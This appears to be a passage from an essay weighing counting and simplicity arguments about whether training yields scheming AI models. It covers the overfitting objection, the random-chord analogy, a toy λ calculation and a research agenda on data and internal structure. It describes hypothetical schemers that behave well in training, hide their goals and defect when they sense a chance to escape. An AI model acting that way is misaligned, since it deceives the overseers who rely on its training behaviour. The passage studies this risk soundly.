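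The ranking could also reverse. Carlsmith notes that a schemer may need extra parameters for reasoning about when to behave well and when to defect, and 50 of these would cancel the saving. He also notes that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong bias towards simplicity would produce models with that goal even if their training was all about gold coins. He doubts this odd prediction. Networks may more easily adopt goals that were prominent in training, but that would help the intended goal too.

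### The overfitting objection

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions, so functions that answer those 992 correctly but fail on most of the others vastly outnumber functions that add. If training picked at random from all the functions that fit the examples, it would almost never find addition, yet networks do learn to generalise on this task.

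Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on other data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to learn such functions. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, although their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Hubinger's calculation also assumes that a trained network has a separate part that stores its goal. Belrose and Pope doubt this, and see a goal as a way of summarising behaviour. Belrose calls this second objection a fallback, needed only if some form of indifference reasoning turns out to be valid.

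Their objection defeats any argument that assumes all functions or goals are equally likely. The experiments on random networks support the objection, because some functions were many orders of magnitude more probable than others.

Belrose and Pope also offer a parody of the simplicity argument, in which a network that overfits is simpler because it can return a constant outside the training set. This parody fails if we measure simplicity by program length. A program that answers the 992 training questions correctly and returns a constant otherwise has to record which questions those were. If they were chosen at random, this takes about 18,000 bits, far more than a program for addition needs.

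Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. This is another rough simplicity argument, with smoothness as the measure, and it too might fail under a different measure. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection removes one reason to expect scheming, but it doesn't by itself justify so low a number.

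### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger answers the overfitting objection by counting programs. A random string of bits, like the coin tosses fed to the universal machine, is more likely to begin with a given short program than with a given long one. Counting all strings equally therefore favours short programs, and it predicts that a network will learn to add rather than memorise. One participant in a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay concludes that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing.

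Another participant asked what counting the possibilities adds once we weight each one by its simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. In the video game, the agent learned to seek the game's coin when the coin was moved in only a couple of percent of the training episodes. The agent learned none of the countless strange rules that also fitted those episodes.

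Defenders of the argument replied that unwanted solutions still far outweigh the wanted ones under any reasonable weighting, but nobody in the discussion calculated such a weighting for a real network. Defenders also say the argument applies only to models that can scheme, which the game agent could not. This fairly limits what the experiment can show, but it also means that successes with simpler models can't count against the argument.

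*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) continued the dispute, comparing it to a paradox about random chords. We draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is ⅓ if we choose its endpoints at random, ½ if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and ¼ if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. The probability is undefined until we say how we draw the chord, and the post argues that the same is true of probabilities about a random AI's goals.

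One reader replied that friendly goals are rare under almost any measure over goals, unless we build specific information about them into the measure. If so, we can learn something without knowing the exact measure. The post's author objected that this argument treats measures as equally likely, and gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author conceded that counting is some evidence, though weaker the less the count resembles actual training.

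I find no reason in these exchanges to dismiss that modest position.

In Carlsmith's more cautious "hazy" version of the argument, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. The same argument could once have been made about overfitting. Experiments have since settled that question, but there are no comparable experiments on models capable of scheming. An argument this rough can justify testing for scheming without showing how likely scheming is.

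### Equal loss, opposite rankings

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose a network with a single weight w, between 0 and 1, predicts

y = (1 − w²) g(x) + w³ x,

plus noise with variance 1. Training uses only the inputs 1 and −1, where g(x) = x and the true answer is also x. For other whole numbers up to a million, g looks up its answer in a table of patternless digits. At w = 1 the network returns x for every input, and at w = 0 it returns g(x). Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree on other inputs.

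On the training inputs, the prediction is (1 − w² + w³)x, so the excess loss is

K = ½w⁴(1 − w)².

Near w = 1, K is about ½(1 − w)², so λ is ½. Near w = 0, K is about ½w⁴, so λ is ¼. With a uniform prior, and ignoring sampling noise, the posterior odds in favour of the rule with the table are about 9 to 1 after 10,000 observations and 28 to 1 after a million.

| Measure | What it favours | Reason |
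|---|---|---|
| Program length | Returning x | The program needs no table |
| Number of rules that fit | Rules with a table | Every different table gives another rule |
| λ | The rule with this table | Its weight can be set less precisely |

Swapping g(x) and x in the formula makes λ favour returning x but leaves the program lengths the same. The network stores both rules whichever one it follows, so only the complexity of selecting a rule matters, as in Carlsmith's comparison of goals. Here, that complexity does not depend on how complicated the rule itself is.

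We can restate Hubinger's argument in terms of λ, although he doesn't do so. A successful schemer behaves the same way in training whatever its long-term goal is. The weights that encode the goal can therefore vary, within limits, without raising the loss, so they add nothing to λ. Suppose an honest model needs k precisely set weights for its goal, a schemer needs r extra ones for its planning, and each adds ½ to λ. The schemer then has the lower λ only if r is less than k, and nobody has measured either number.

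Murfet was cautious about what follows from his result that λ can reward error correction as well as short programs. In 2024 he said that a better understanding of inductive biases might help determine how likely deceptive alignment is, but that researchers did not yet have that understanding.

### The case for a theory of data and structure

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment depends on developing such a theory. It points out that most alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines how it behaves in new situations. Two networks can fit the same data through different internal algorithms, so good results in training don't show which algorithm a network has learned.

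They imagine developers who write thousands of pages of specifications, for which the intended behaviour is the unique best fit. A shortcut that satisfies most of them would have a slightly higher loss, but might have a lower λ. As with the competing regions described earlier, the posterior would then favour the shortcut until there was enough data for its higher loss to outweigh its lower λ. Even perfectly specified data might therefore produce the wrong behaviour.

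More data eventually lowers the odds of a shortcut, because it fits the data worse. But a schemer fits the training data as well as an honest model does, so if it had the lower λ, more data of the same kind would only increase the odds in its favour.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call their argument a proof of concept. They don't estimate λ for an aligned or misaligned solution in any network, and they acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find what the posterior prefers. They expect shortcuts to use fewer effective parameters. This is plausible, but a shortcut's shorter description wouldn't be enough to establish it.

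They also answer two objections to the search for a theory. The first is that trial and error has worked so far and may keep working. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at higher pressures and temperatures. The second is that networks may be too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on safeguards and policy. They accept that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but think recent progress in finding interpretable structure inside language models justifies trying.

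Their proposed research includes learning to choose data that produce a particular internal structure. Wang and Murfet made an early attempt in their bracket experiments, but they identified the learned rule from the networks' answers. A model hiding its goal might pass any such behavioural test, so researchers would also need to examine its internal structure.
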